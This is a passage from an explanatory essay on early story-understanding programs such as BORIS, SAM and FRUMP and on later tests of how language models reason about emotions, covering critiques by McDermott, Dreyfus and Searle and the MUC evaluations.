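The scheme also ignored whether an outcome was deserved. The psychologist Ira Roseman, whose 1979 paper inspired much of the scheme, had made deservingness one of his five dimensions of emotion. Dyer left it out because it would have required more knowledge of cultural values. So a man who loses his bonus because a colleague reported him honestly gets the same entry for anger as a man whose colleague lied.

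Mistaken beliefs cause more trouble because the goal situation records what has happened to a goal, but not whether the character has found out. If Anne's moving the marble counts as a failure of Sally's goal, the forward rule implies that Sally is angry as soon as the marble moves, even though she is still out of the room. BORIS's knowledge rules had the same weakness.

BORIS did better with mistakes about the future, such as David's assurance to George that he would win, because it had the expectation component. When asked about the verdict, BORIS answered that George was surprised and that David felt guilty because of what he had told George.

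Even here, BORIS ignored the word "only" in the sentence "David could only offer George his condolences." Dyer reports that readers took "only" as a sarcastic comment on David's incompetence. When the story was changed so that David had warned George he might lose, they took the same sentence as sincere.

### Plot units and appraisal theory

Dyer's thesis adviser, Wendy Lehnert, used even fewer distinctions. *Plot Units and Narrative Summarization* (Lehnert, 1981) has just three states: a positive event, a negative event and a neutral mental state, such as wanting something. Causal links join these into *plot units*. In one of her examples, John's car won't start (negative), he wants to get it started (mental), and his neighbour Paul starts it (positive). Together these make up a solved problem. Overlapping plot units form the plot, and a program can use the pattern of overlaps to decide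 what to include in a summary.

Plot units describe how stories are built rather than what people feel. *Recognizing Thematic Units In Narratives* describes an experiment in which people sorted 36 stories into groups. Plot units generally fitted the groupings well, which supports them as an account of which stories readers find alike. But they would represent anger, guilt and grief with the same minus sign. In the plot unit for a double-cross, one character promises to help and then deliberately does the opposite. The unit records the promise as a positive event for the victim, but not that the victim believes it.

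BORIS's scheme is closer to what psychologists call *appraisal theory*, which holds that emotions come from a person's evaluation of an event and not directly from the event. Andrew Ortony, who had commented on a draft of Dyer's chapter, published an influential version with Gerald Clore and Allan Collins in 1988. In their account, people judge events by their goals, actions by their standards, and objects by their tastes. The account treats relief and disappointment much as BORIS does. It defines anger as requiring both an unwelcome event and an action that the angry person considers blameworthy, which covers some of what Dyer had left out.

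Appraisal theory also gives the right answer about Sally. Her anger depends on how she sees the situation, so it cannot start until she finds out. But a program based on the theory would still have to work out how she sees it, and there were few such programs to learn from. In *The Affective Reasoner*, a thesis about a program for reasoning about emotions, Elliott (1992) was still asking why so little had been done to build working models.

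### Emotion questions for language models

To test how language models reason about emotions, researchers vary the goals and outcomes in a story and compare the models' answers with people's.

*Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) did this systematically with 1,280 questions, half of which included a picture of a facial expression. In one story, Amy applies to a state college and a private one. The versions differ in which college she wants, whether she thinks she can influence the decision, and which college accepts her. Some questions ask what emotion she feels. Others work backwards, as with Ruth's relief, and ask which college she wanted, given the result and her emotion.

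The researchers collected answers from 567 people, about 20 for each question. On the text-only stories like Amy's, people choosing among four emotions agreed with the majority 64 per cent of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 62 per cent. When the question was whether the outcome was what the character wanted, guessing would score 50 per cent and people scored 86 per cent. GPT-4 scored 89 per cent when told to reason step by step and 71 per cent when not.

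Another result from Gandhi and colleagues bears on Dyer's dictionary, because it shows that a tidy set of definitions can disagree with most readers. Before collecting any answers, they labelled each story with the emotion that appraisal theory predicts. In the stories about whether an outcome was safe and expected, these labels matched the majority's choice only 41 per cent of the time, while people agreed with one another 69 per cent of the time.

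*Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (2025) used labels from theory as the right answers. Its stories were about the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other. Models tended to link anger with unfairness whatever the context. That looks like word association, though an answer that differs from the theory may still match what people would say.

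Amy's story rules out the simplest kind of word association. Getting into the state college is good news in half of the versions and bad news in the other half, so the word "accepted" doesn't indicate how she feels. But the story states her goal outright, in nearly the same words as the outcome, so a rule could predict whether she is pleased by checking whether the same college follows "wants to go to" and "accepted at". Amy also always knows the result, so the questions never test whether a model can distinguish what happened from what she thinks happened.

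Two studies from 2026 used harder material. For *Chiaroscuro for Emotions*, Bommana, Saim and Jiang (2026) wrote 1,000 short scenes with the help of GPT-5.2. In each scene, one event pleases one person and upsets another, and the text avoids about seventy emotion words and telltale expressions. The best of seven models, GPT-5.5, scored 67.3 out of 100 on a measure that weights each emotion equally and penalises both missing an emotion and naming it too often. The two human annotators scored 93.0.

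The human figure overstates human accuracy because the annotators were scored against answers they had agreed on together. Before discussing their differences, they had agreed on 84 per cent of the positive emotions and 88 per cent of the negative ones. Most of GPT-5.5's errors involved positive emotions. It identified 96 per cent of the cases of relief but only 20 per cent of the cases of joy, and it labelled most of the joy it missed as relief. Relief requires an earlier threat under both Dyer's definition and that of Bommana and colleagues. GPT-5.5 may have failed to check for one, or it may draw the line between joy and relief differently from the two annotators.

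The test is also easier than it sounds, because models chose from five positive emotions for one person and five negative emotions for the other, so they never had to work out who was pleased. In one scene, a bedroom door jams. The daughter inside knows that it will stay shut, while her mother in the hallway thinks someone is forcing it. The scene would be a better test of an emotion based on a mistaken belief if it didn't state the mother's belief. As written, a model can get from "forcing the door" to "fear" without considering what she has seen.

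*CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 true stories from people who also reported what they had felt and how they had viewed the event. Other people read half of the stories and guessed what the narrators had reported. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers overlapped with the narrators' reports more than the human readers' did for negative emotions (0.64 against 0.56, where 1 is a perfect match), but less for positive emotions (0.49 against 0.62).

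The researchers then kept the story fixed but replaced the narrator's accompanying account of how she saw the event with that of a reader who had seen it differently, for example in how much control the narrator had. If a model infers emotions from such evaluations, its predictions should change to match. The predictions of Claude, GPT-5.2 and a Qwen model generally did. Llama and PsyLLM had also beaten the human readers on negative emotions, but their predictions followed the change much less closely. A good score on emotion labels can therefore overstate how much a model relies on a person's view of events.

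This comes closer than the other studies to separating inference from association, because only the interpretation changes. But the replacement was free text, and a more negative interpretation probably contains more negative words. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that following the change does not prove causal reasoning.

Models also did worse on negative emotions when given their own explanations instead of the narrator's, with GPT-5.2's score falling by 0.10. In the 2024 study, by contrast, step-by-step reasoning had helped. One likely reason for the difference is that Amy's story contains everything a model needs, while a true story requires the model to infer how the narrator saw things.

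### An item that would separate them

A better item would leave the character's belief unstated and make her emotion depend on it. For example:

Nora loves her grandmother's ring. She and Theo are admiring it at the kitchen sink. Nora goes out to the shed just *after* Theo drops the ring down the drain. While she is there, he *gets it out*. How does Nora feel about the ring while she is in the shed?

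Changing "after" to "before", and "gets it out" to "finds that he can't get it out", gives four versions:

| | Theo gets the ring out | Theo can't get it out |
|---|---|---|
| Nora leaves just after he drops it | Upset, though the ring is safe | Upset |
| Nora leaves just before he drops it | Untroubled | Untroubled, though the ring is lost |

A model that associates "down the drain" with distress will answer "upset" every time and get two of the four right. A model that uses only what happened to Nora's goal, as BORIS's rules did, will also get two right. To get all four right, a model has to use what Nora saw or learn that the word "after" predicts the answer "upset" here. A tester can prevent this shortcut by using many stories that convey what the character saw in different ways.

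The item can also test goals. Suppose Nora has always hated the ring and wants an excuse to stop wearing it. If she leaves just after Theo drops it, she should now be pleased, even though he gets it out while she is in the shed.

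## Demonstrations on stories chosen by the programmers

The usual evidence that an early story program worked was a printed session: a story, questions about it, and the program's answers. The programmers chose the story and the questions, and decided which sessions to publish. Dyer's thesis opens with probably the most impressive session of the period, in which BORIS reads a story called DIVORCE-1.

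### What BORIS answered

DIVORCE-1 is about 280 words long and concerns two former college roommates, Richard and Paul. Richard once borrowed money from Paul and never repaid it. Paul writes to say that his wife, Sarah, wants a divorce, along with the car, the house, the children and alimony, and that he hopes Richard, the only lawyer he knows, will do him a favour. Richard phones him and they arrange to have lunch. On the way, Richard nearly hits an old man with his car, which upsets him, and he has three drinks at the restaurant. He then spills coffee on Paul and offers to drive him home to change. Paul walks into the bedroom, finds Sarah with another man and nearly has a heart attack. He then realises this is a blessing, because Richard is there as a witness.

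Four of BORIS's answers look like mind-reading:

| Question | BORIS's answer | What the story leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Why Paul wrote to Richard | PAUL WANTED RICHARD TO BE HIS LAWYER. | That Richard is a lawyer |
| How Paul felt about Richard's call | PAUL WAS HAPPY BECAUSE RICHARD AGREED TO BE PAUL'S LAWYER. | That Richard agreed |
| Why Richard got drunk | RICHARD WAS UPSET ABOUT ALMOST RUNNING OVER THE OLD MAN. | That he drank because he was upset |
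| What happened to Paul at home | PAUL CAUGHT SARAH COMMITTING ADULTERY. | What Sarah and the man were doing |

Dyer gives the rule the program used to infer that Richard is a lawyer. If a character tells someone about a goal he needs help with, and the story never names the helper, then the person he told is probably the helper. Paul writes to Richard that he needs a lawyer, so the program infers that Richard is the lawyer. Human readers of DIVORCE-1 commonly draw the same conclusion. But if a woman wrote to her sister that she needed a surgeon, the program would use the same rule to infer that the sister is a surgeon.

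Another answer seems to show a sense of what matters in a story. When Dyer asked what happened at the restaurant, BORIS answered that Richard spilled coffee on Paul, although it could have answered that they ate lunch. BORIS treated "What happened?" as a request for something interesting, so it first looked for events that matched its stored patterns of mishaps and failed plans. This is a good rule because the memorable events in stories are very often failures, and BORIS could apply it without judging what mattered at this particular lunch.

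When asked why Richard congratulated Paul, BORIS gave an answer that is wrong if taken literally: "PAUL WON THE DIVORCE CASE." As Dyer points out later in the thesis, the story ends with Paul expecting to win and never reaches a court. BORIS reported a character's belief as fact, as it did with Susan's kidnapping. But according to the story, Sarah's case "was shot", and BORIS had just been asked why she lost, so a person might well have given the same answer. Still, one of Dyer's human readers noticed, as BORIS did not, that Paul would need a different lawyer because Richard would have to testify.

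The order of the questions matters too. The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus had shown that questioning eyewitnesses can change what they remember, and Dyer found that questioning BORIS could change its memory of a story. BORIS also began some searches in the setting that the previous question was about. Dyer defends this with an experiment in which people were asked what had happened to George at home in the second divorce story. Those who had just answered a question about the restaurant said that he found his wife in bed with another man, while those who had just answered one about the court said that he got a large bill. BORIS resembled people in this way, but its answers in a session were therefore not independent, and the programmer chose the order of the questions.

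### What BORIS had to work with

BORIS had a vocabulary of about 300 words and 20 phrases. Dyer writes that little effort had gone into extending it beyond the words in DIVORCE-1 and DIVORCE-2 and those BORIS needed for its answers. When describing the vocabulary, he does not mention KIDNAP-0, the story of the hoax kidnapping. BORIS had gone through several versions, and an earlier one may have read that story. If so, the three sessions together do not show what any single version could do.

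The small vocabulary limited how many stories BORIS could read, and it also made those stories easier to understand. For instance, BORIS had two meanings for "case", a whole legal dispute and a chain of reasoning that somebody presents, so it never had to rule out other meanings, such as a case of beer.

The rules were in more than 100 procedures that Dyer called *demons*. A demon waits until some condition holds and then acts. One demon looks earlier in the sentence for a person who could be performing an action. BORIS activated about five demons per word, and more than 1,000 over all of DIVORCE-2. It took 20 minutes to read the story and answer about 30 questions, and a complete record of this work filled over 300 single-spaced pages.

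BORIS inferred its answers. It has far more machinery than anyone would need to store thirty answers and print them on request, and the demon that looks for the performer of an action works on any sentence of the right form. But the programmers developed the inference process on the same stories they used to demonstrate it. They had people read a story such as DIVORCE-1 and answer questions about it, then used the results to guide the design, which partly explains any resemblance between BORIS's answers and a person's.

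Dyer and his colleagues also demonstrated BORIS live at a conference in Vancouver in 1981. A live demonstration rules out edited output, but it does little to address the programmers' choice of story, because a visitor who wanted to try a new one would have had to write it using a vocabulary of 300 words, mostly about divorce, restaurants and driving.

### Whether the second story showed generality

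Dyer saw that a program able to read only one story would look like a trick, so he also used DIVORCE-2, a story about George and his lawyer, David, in which George himself catches Ann with another man. On page 14 of the thesis, Dyer writes that BORIS could read it without any knowledge beyond what DIVORCE-1 had required. But on page 16 he writes that he first had to add "some knowledge and processing rules", although he changed nothing where the two stories required the same knowledge.

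These statements conflict, and the second is more believable because it is more specific and makes the program look less general. This leaves the narrower claim that BORIS could reuse its knowledge in a story with different wording, order of events and ending.

In both DIVORCE-1 and DIVORCE-2, somebody spills a drink, and BORIS used the same pattern for accidental harm to interpret the spill. In DIVORCE-1, a friend spills the drink and offers to drive the victim home. In DIVORCE-2, a waitress spills it, so BORIS also classed the spill as bad service, which explained why George refused to pay.

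The legal reasoning is a harder case. BORIS had five rules for it:

1. If one party breaks a contract, side with the other.
2. To convince somebody that an event happened, provide evidence.
3. An eyewitness is good evidence.
4. A witness with a conflict of interest is not trustworthy.
5. Other things being equal, a divorcing wife gets the house and children.

Paul expects to win in DIVORCE-1 because of the first three rules. In DIVORCE-2, David expects George to win for the same reasons, but the judge also applies the fourth and fifth rules. George is the only witness and also a party to the case, so his evidence doesn't count, and Ann wins by default. Getting opposite outcomes from one set of rules is impressive, but the last two rules, which decide DIVORCE-2, aren't needed for DIVORCE-1. They may well be among the rules Dyer added for DIVORCE-2.

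BORIS's answer in the DIVORCE-2 session is also weaker than the one in the chapter that explains it, and the sessions are the better guide to what the program produced. The chapter illustrates how BORIS would explain George's defeat with the answer that the judge did not consider George an acceptable witness. In the session, BORIS answered "GEORGE DID NOT HAVE A WITNESS TO THE VIOLATION," which is close to the story's own phrase, "without a witness", and leaves out why George himself did not count as one.

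DIVORCE-2 also came from the same people as DIVORCE-1, and they knew what BORIS could handle. Dyer remarks on how hard it is to make up a story that requires exactly the same knowledge as DIVORCE-1. A divorce story by someone who had never seen the program would have been a much better test, even if BORIS had failed at the first unfamiliar word.

### Adultery in the bedroom

The answer about Sarah's adultery is the most striking of the four, because the story says only that Paul "walked into the bedroom and found Sarah with another man". Dyer explains how BORIS worked out the rest:

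1. Paul has walked into the bedroom, so the setting is a bedroom.
2. Sarah and another man are together there, and the story does not state what they are doing.
3. BORIS looks up what people do in bedrooms and finds three activities: sleeping, changing clothes and having sex.
4. Sex is the only activity between people on the list, so that is what Sarah and the man are doing.
5. Sarah is married to Paul, so she has broken the rule of sexual fidelity in the marriage contract.
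6. Paul has seen this for himself, so BORIS applies its pattern for catching somebody red-handed.

That pattern includes the victim's surprise, so BORIS could interpret Paul's near heart attack as surprise rather than a medical problem. The chain of inferences is clever and produces the same interpretation as nearly every reader's, but the conclusion about Sarah depends on a list with only one suitable entry.

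An *altered story*, meaning a version with a small change that should or should not change the answer, makes the weakness visible. Suppose the passage read:

The bedroom window was broken, and a man had come to repair it. When Paul walked into the bedroom and found Sarah with the man, he nearly had a heart attack. He had thought that the house was empty.

This is an exercise on paper, not a run of BORIS. It assumes that BORIS has the extra words in its vocabulary and has stored nothing about repairs that it could apply to two people in a bedroom. The setting is still a bedroom, the story still does not state what Sarah and the man are doing together, and sex is still the only activity between people on the list. So BORIS would infer that Sarah was committing adultery, and if asked what happened to Paul at home, it would give the same answer as before.

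A human reader may also think briefly of adultery, but will drop the idea because the window explains why the man is there. The rule applied whenever the setting was known and the activity was not, without checking for such an explanation.

A programmer could fix this by adding household repairs to the list, but BORIS would then have two possible explanations for any man in a bedroom and would need another rule to choose between them. Doctors, removal men and brothers would raise the same problem. The original inference worked partly because BORIS had so little information about bedrooms. Charniak had a similar problem with a later program, which explained characters' motives by following links through stored knowledge. Mueller quotes him as doubting, in 1986, that the method could find the important inferences in a very large database, and as admitting that the program "finds a lot of garbage".

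### SAM's one script

The restaurant program SAM had worked under even tighter limits. Lehnert's *Cognition, Computers, and Car Bombs* (1994) described its state in 1975, when the Yale students finished it in time for a conference at MIT. Schank had insisted on having a working program to talk about.

SAM had only one script at that point. Its vocabulary covered only the two or three stories it could read, and nobody had tried its question-answering rules on any questions except those in the demonstration. The students also wrote the stories to suit the program, using only events in the restaurant script, as few words as they could, and sentences that the sentence analyser could handle. SAM's only information about lobsters was that they were food. In Lehnert's words, the students had "carefully engineered" SAM to handle the input it was designed to handle.

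The lobster answer is weaker evidence of understanding because SAM had only one script in memory and never had to decide which script a story called for. A person who reads that John sat down and a woman brought him a menu has to recognise that he is in a restaurant, but the restaurant script was the only one SAM could apply. Later versions of SAM had several scripts and could do much more, so Lehnert's description applies only to the early demonstration.

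### Names, gaps and the Chinese room

McDermott (1976), an AI researcher himself, objected in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* to programmers naming parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped to produce. In a passage quoted in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), he writes that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is, until proven innocent, "merely begging the question". He advised calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether anybody still believed that it carried out some part of understanding.

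The advice works well on the bedroom rule:

| With BORIS's kind of names | With neutral names |
|---|---|
| The setting is a bedroom | The setting is S3 |
| People sleep, change clothes and have sex in bedrooms | S3 lists A1, A2 and A3 |
| Only sex is an activity between people | Only A3 has places for two people |
| Sarah and the man are having sex | X and Y fill the places in A3 |
| Sarah has broken her marriage contract with Paul | X has link L to Z, so add V |
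| Paul has caught her red-handed | Z is at S3, so add R |

The two columns describe the same operations. A reader who saw only the second column would not guess that the program was inferring an affair, let alone a husband's humiliation. Readers also associate words in BORIS's English output, such as "caught" and "adultery", with much that the program never represented.

Good names still help programmers, and renaming a program's parts does not take away its abilities. The left-hand column could be a fair description if the program used its entry for marriage in enough of the ways that people use the idea. McDermott argued that the programmer has to show this. AI researchers in general used such words rather freely. A year later Simon, in *Artificial Intelligence Systems That Understand*, observed that terms such as "thinking" and "understanding" were probably more common in AI than in experimental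 psychology.

In the 1979 edition of *What Computers Can't Do*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus raised questions about a restaurant visit that lay outside the script and that no programmer would think to answer in advance. They included whether the waitress was wearing clothes when she came to the table, whether she walked forwards or backwards, and whether the customer ate with his mouth or his ear. If the program can't answer them, Dreyfus argued, its right answers to other questions begin to look like tricks or lucky guesses. Schank's program treated a restaurant running out of food as no less strange than a customer responding by eating the chef. Dreyfus reported that Schank had agreed, at a talk in Berkeley in 1977, that a script was not enough for understanding a restaurant visit.

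Dreyfus did not think programmers could solve this by adding facts. According to notes from his lecture, *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98* (1998), people were optimistic around 1970 that larger and larger artificial worlds would eventually duplicate human intelligence, and then the problems began to surface.

"Lucky guesses" is too strong for SAM or BORIS. A program can have a real method for explaining why George is angry and no information about which way waitresses walk. The AFFECT structure, which tied emotions to goals, would work equally well with or without that information. But Dreyfus's questions are useful because they come from an outsider. A program may answer a question its programmers chose by using a rule they wrote for it, and an outsider's question rules that out with almost no effort.

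John Searle's objection, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), would apply even if a program could answer every question Dreyfus asked. Searle took Schank's programs as his main example. In one of Searle's stories, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, people say no, and Searle granted that a program could give the same answer.

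Searle then imagined himself locked in a room, doing the program's job by hand. He cannot read Chinese. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and passing other symbols back. He does not know that the batches are a script, a story and some questions, or that the symbols he passes back are answers. If the rules are good enough, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he has no idea that the story is about a hamburger. Since he has done everything the program does, Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

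The most common reply to Searle is that he is only part of the system, and that he, the rules and the papers together understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise all the rules, do the work in his head and still not understand a word. His critics reply that this would only put the system inside him.

The dispute is about what understanding is, so no result with stories could settle it. A program might keep a perfect record of what Sally has seen, predict her behaviour in a thousand new stories, and still be open to Searle's argument, as SAM was. Evidence can, however, show whether a program has such a record and uses it. Searle also noted that he was not saying Schank himself claimed that the programs literally understood.

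### The builders' defence

The builders admitted most of the limitations. Lehnert writes that nobody at Yale thought SAM was more than a prototype, built to show that a computer could use scripts to connect the events in a story. She compares it to an amoeba, which will disappoint anyone hoping for a good conversation but is not a failure as an amoeba. Unfortunately, SAM looked like a gifted conversationalist at first glance. She adds that people very easily attribute intelligence to a computer, and that it seems childish to blame the computer for that.

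This is a fair defence of SAM, but it doesn't make the session better evidence. If people are so easily impressed, a programmer who prints only the successes can expect to mislead them, even with caveats. Lehnert was also uneasy about the standard excuse that researchers had to learn to walk before they could run. She heard it as a student and repeated it to her own students, while researchers made no progress in 5, 10 or 15 years on getting programs to work on ordinary text. She later built programs for shared tests on texts that the developers had not seen.

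Dyer went further in his conclusion, writing that every natural language program was "by nature a 'failure'" because none had solved the problem of natural language. He saw commercial programs as solutions, but programs like BORIS as experimental objects that mattered for what people learned by building them and watching them break down.

He gave three reasons why building BORIS had been worthwhile. It had occasionally produced unexpected results, such as questions changing its memory. It had given psychologists ideas for experiments on human readers. It had also shown where the theory was weak, because a programmer finds out exactly where a theory fails to specify what to do next.

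The third reason is the best, and it is also a reason to distrust printed sessions. Dyer observes that a thesis emphasises what worked, while the builder also knows where the program is fragile and where it fails outright. An outsider needs that knowledge most to judge the program, but a list of correct answers leaves it out.

Dyer did report some of BORIS's limits. For example, he writes that readers of DIVORCE-1 were often bothered that a lawyer would get drunk while working on a case and that his client would then let him drive. BORIS essentially ignored both. It could explain why Richard, the lawyer, drank and why he offered Paul, his client, a lift, but it did not recognize that the combination was odd. This failure is better evidence of how deeply BORIS understood the story than several of its correct answers are.

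Dyer also defended the lack of a score. He wrote that no simple measure, such as a claim that the program correctly reads every story of up to 100 words, was attainable for a program that reads complicated stories. No such claim could be made for BORIS, mainly because it would have failed on almost all stories of that length. Dyer could still have given somebody else the list of 300 words, asked for ten new stories and counted how many questions BORIS answered correctly.

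The sessions show that a particular set of rules can lead from these sentences to these answers. That was worth knowing in 1982, when it was far from obvious that anyone could write down enough about divorce, friendship and spilled coffee for a program to understand a single page. The sessions also offered more than a theory on paper could, because a computer has no common sense with which to fill gaps in the theory. They do not show how often the rules would work on other stories, and the altered bedroom passage suggests that changing one sentence could make them fail.

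### GPT-4 in 2023

Demonstrations of this kind returned in March 2023, when Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a long paper of examples from an early version of OpenAI's language model GPT-4. Models have improved greatly since, so the paper's interest here is historical.

One example is a modern version of the Sally-Anne story. Alice saves a photo in a shared online folder, and Bob moves it to another folder without telling her. The software does not notify her either. GPT-4 correctly answered that Alice would look for the photo in the first folder. In another example, two people argue about a missing "zurfin", a nonsense word that Bubeck and colleagues used partly to prevent the model from relying on memorised text. GPT-4 explained what each person might be feeling. Bubeck and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 had a very advanced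 level of theory of mind, though they added that their tests were not exhaustive.

As at Yale, the people who made the claim picked the stories, and they printed a handful of conversations. The story about the photo has the same weakness as the story it was modeled on, because naming the place where the object was first gives the right answer. The photo story also says that nobody told Alice about the move, so GPT-4 did not have to infer that.

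But the explanation for SAM does not apply to GPT-4. Nobody had written GPT-4 a script for shared folders or limited its vocabulary to the words in the demonstration. It could take a story on almost any subject from a stranger, and it would have handled Dreyfus's waitress example easily. However, its training data probably contained the Sally-Anne story many times, much as BORIS had rules that its programmers had developed on the test stories.

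A sceptic of BORIS can look up the bedroom rule and see where it would fail. Bubeck and colleagues had no such rule to print for GPT-4's answer about Alice's folder. But OpenAI released a version of GPT-4 to paying customers in the month their paper appeared, so anyone who doubted the answer could change a sentence in the story and ask again, which readers of Dyer's thesis could not do with BORIS. Researchers soon ran such tests.

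## Tests on texts the programmers had not seen

BORIS's programmers had to write its stories themselves, because hardly any other text used only the words in its vocabulary. FRUMP, the Yale program that skimmed the news, took its stories from the United Press International (UPI) wire, so nobody at Yale knew what the next one would be. Its builder, DeJong (1979), in *Skimming Stories in Real Time*, criticised earlier programs that worked on one or two particular sentences and whose builders assumed that a practical version would only need more vocabulary. His thesis also includes a count of failures, which the BORIS sessions lack.

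### FRUMP on the news wire

FRUMP could process news stories it had not seen because it looked for very little in each one. It had 48 sketchy scripts, each listing only the main events in one kind of story. The script for a demonstration had six: the demonstrators arrive, they march, the police arrive, the demonstrators make their views known to their target, they attack the target, and they attack the police. FRUMP used a story's first paragraph to choose a script, and skipped the story if it couldn't choose one. It then searched the text for the script's events and the people or countries involved, and ignored everything else.

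On 5 April 1979, DeJong ran the program on the wire for 24 hours.

| Stories on 5 April 1979 | Number |
|---|---|
| Arrived on the wire | 368 |
| Suitable for a script of some kind | 121 |
| Covered by one of FRUMP's 48 scripts | 29 |
| Understood correctly | 11 |

Of the 29 stories that FRUMP had a script for, it got two nearly right, ignored 13, and applied the wrong script to the rest. It also applied scripts to several stories that fit none of them, which brought the false alarms to about a dozen. In total, FRUMP applied a script to about 25 stories that day and was wrong on roughly half of them.

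The eleven stories FRUMP understood on 5 April were 3 per cent of those on the wire. DeJong says it usually understood 8 to 12 per cent, and he attributes the low result to an unusual day. Only a third of the stories suited scripts, instead of the normal half, and FRUMP had scripts for under a quarter of those, instead of nearly 30 per cent. His figures suggest that this explains only part of the shortfall. On a normal day, FRUMP would have had the right script for about 15 per cent of the stories on the wire. If it had understood 38 per cent of those, as it did on 5 April, it would have understood about 6 per cent of the wire. To reach 10 per cent, it would have needed to understand two thirds of the stories for which it had the right script.

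The abstract of *Prediction and substantiation* (1979), a journal article about FRUMP, states that the program "routinely understands stories it has never before seen" and gives no success rate. The claim is true if "routinely" means that FRUMP understood several new stories a day.

Missing words caused 11 of the 24 errors that DeJong counted that day, and missing scripts caused nine. He also gives examples of both from the previous month. In one story, a bomb went off in Jerusalem at about the time Egypt and Israel signed their peace treaty in Washington. FRUMP had a script for treaties but none for bombings, so it reported that Egypt and Israel had agreed to a treaty. In another, Arab states pledged money to help Ugandan president Idi Amin fight off an invasion from Tanzania. FRUMP's dictionary lacked the word "pledged", so the program reported that Amin had sent troops into Tanzania. After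 DeJong's group added the word, FRUMP reported that Arab nations had given Amin aid.

DeJong thought more work would fix such failures. He saw no obstacle in principle to adding four or five thousand words, and FRUMP improved when his group added what was missing.

But one of the summaries he presents as a success has a different fault. In February 1979, UPI reported that the United States was "ready to resume" diplomatic relations with Iraq. FRUMP's summary was that the two countries had established diplomatic ties. DeJong was pleased because FRUMP had found the right script without an obvious keyword such as "recognize". However, the Americans had only said that they were willing, and the two countries did not restore relations until 1984. FRUMP had every word it needed, but the entries it filled in could only record a diplomatic link between two countries, not one country's wish for a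 link that did not yet exist. The corrected story about Amin has the same fault, since it turns a promise of aid into aid.

DeJong acknowledged a large gap in FRUMP, which could not handle stories that fit no sketchy script. His example is a newspaper item about Hero Zzyzzx, the last person in the Madison telephone book. Zzyzzx gets calls at all hours from drunks, children and insomniacs, but he keeps his number listed because an interesting young lady occasionally rings. DeJong writes that a program would need information about people's emotions and their causes to see the point of this story. FRUMP read far more widely than BORIS partly because it left out such subjects, which BORIS was built to handle.

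### The Message Understanding Conferences

DeJong's acceptance of the Iraq summary shows why somebody other than the programmer should mark the answers. The Message Understanding Conferences (MUC), which the US Defense Department's research agency supported from 1987, came to do this on a large scale. For the third, in 1991, fifteen teams developed their programs on 1,300 news texts about terrorism in Latin America, then ran them on 100 texts that none of the teams had seen. Lehnert, who took part, calls the conference the first attempt at a serious evaluation of written-language processing.

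The programs did not answer questions in English. For each terrorist incident in a text, they had to fill in a template, a form with slots for such things as the date, place, weapon, perpetrator and victims. People had filled in the correct templates by hand, and a scoring program compared the two. It reported two main figures:

recall = correct information extracted ÷ all the information in the answer key

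precision = correct information extracted ÷ all the information extracted

A program can get high precision by filling in only the slots it is likely to get right, but its recall will suffer. Filling in every slot it can will tend to raise recall and lower precision.

One of the test texts reports the murder of El Salvador's attorney general, Roberto Garcia Alvarado, by a bomb on the roof of his car. Lehnert, Cardie and colleagues, in *University of Massachusetts*, trace how their program read it for the fourth conference, in 1992:

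1. The word "killing" triggers a pattern for murder, which takes the attorney general as the victim.
2. The word "accused" triggers a pattern for a perpetrator, which takes the guerrilla organisation FMLN.
3. The two patterns come from one sentence, so the program combines them into a single incident.
4. Two sentences later, "exploded" triggers a pattern for a bombing, with the same victim, so the program adds the bomb to the incident.

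The answer key for this incident had 28 pieces of information. The program supplied 19, of which 17 were right and two were partly right. For example, it gave the country but not the city. Counting each partly right answer as half, recall was 18/28, or 64 per cent, and precision was 18/19, or 95 per cent. Most of the information it left out concerned the driver and the two bodyguards, whom the program had missed.

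The Massachusetts program separated accusations from facts better than BORIS, which stated as fact that Susan had been kidnapped when a stranger had only claimed to have kidnapped her. The MUC template had a slot for how certain the perpetrator's identity was, and when the program found the word "accused", it filled the slot with "suspected or accused by authorities". It could make this distinction only because the template's designers had included a slot for it.

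They had provided no place for motives. In the same text, the president-elect, Alfredo Cristiani, says the guerrillas attacked because the attorney general had warned that he would take measures against them. Later he says they want to provoke the army so they can exploit its reaction abroad. The second remark is about what one group hopes another will do, and an in-depth story understander would have had to represent it. The program lost no marks even though, according to the trace, neither remark changed anything in its memory.

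That text was one of its better ones. In a second paper for the same conference, Lehnert and colleagues give the official results on two sets of unseen texts:

| | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| First test set | 47% | 57% |
| Second test set | 48% | 45% |

The program found a little under half of the information it should have, and about half of what it reported was right. Precision was lower on the second set mainly because the program filled in 31 templates for incidents not in the answer key, compared with 16 on the first. Many of these were military clashes, which did not count as terrorism. The program could recognise an attack but was poor at identifying the kind of target.

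These were good results for the time. The group's previous program had posted the highest combined scores at the third conference. Lehnert, who had also worked on SAM, was unusually well placed to judge what had improved. She writes that the new program "understands terrorism about as well as SAM understood restaurants", and compares it to a very small child who is oddly preoccupied with terrorism. When it processed the the phrase "the killing of two birds", it had no entry for birds, treated the word as a name, and recorded a murder. But she also writes that it was much more robust and general than SAM. It could handle long, complicated sentences written by strangers, and usually extracted the information it needed with a sparse dictionary.

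Between 1975 and 1992, programs became much better at handling unfamiliar text, but by Lehnert's account they understood their subjects no more deeply. The comparison distinguishes these two abilities, which a demonstration conflates.

She explains that SAM's programmers had worked backwards from two or three stories to the rules that would handle them, while the Massachusetts group worked backwards from 1,300 texts. For the 1991 conference, three skilled people spent about 1,500 hours writing a dictionary of patterns. For 1992, a tool called AutoSlog used the texts and the correct templates to propose 1,356 patterns. A first-year student picked out the usable ones in eight hours, and the resulting dictionary did nearly as well as the handwritten one.

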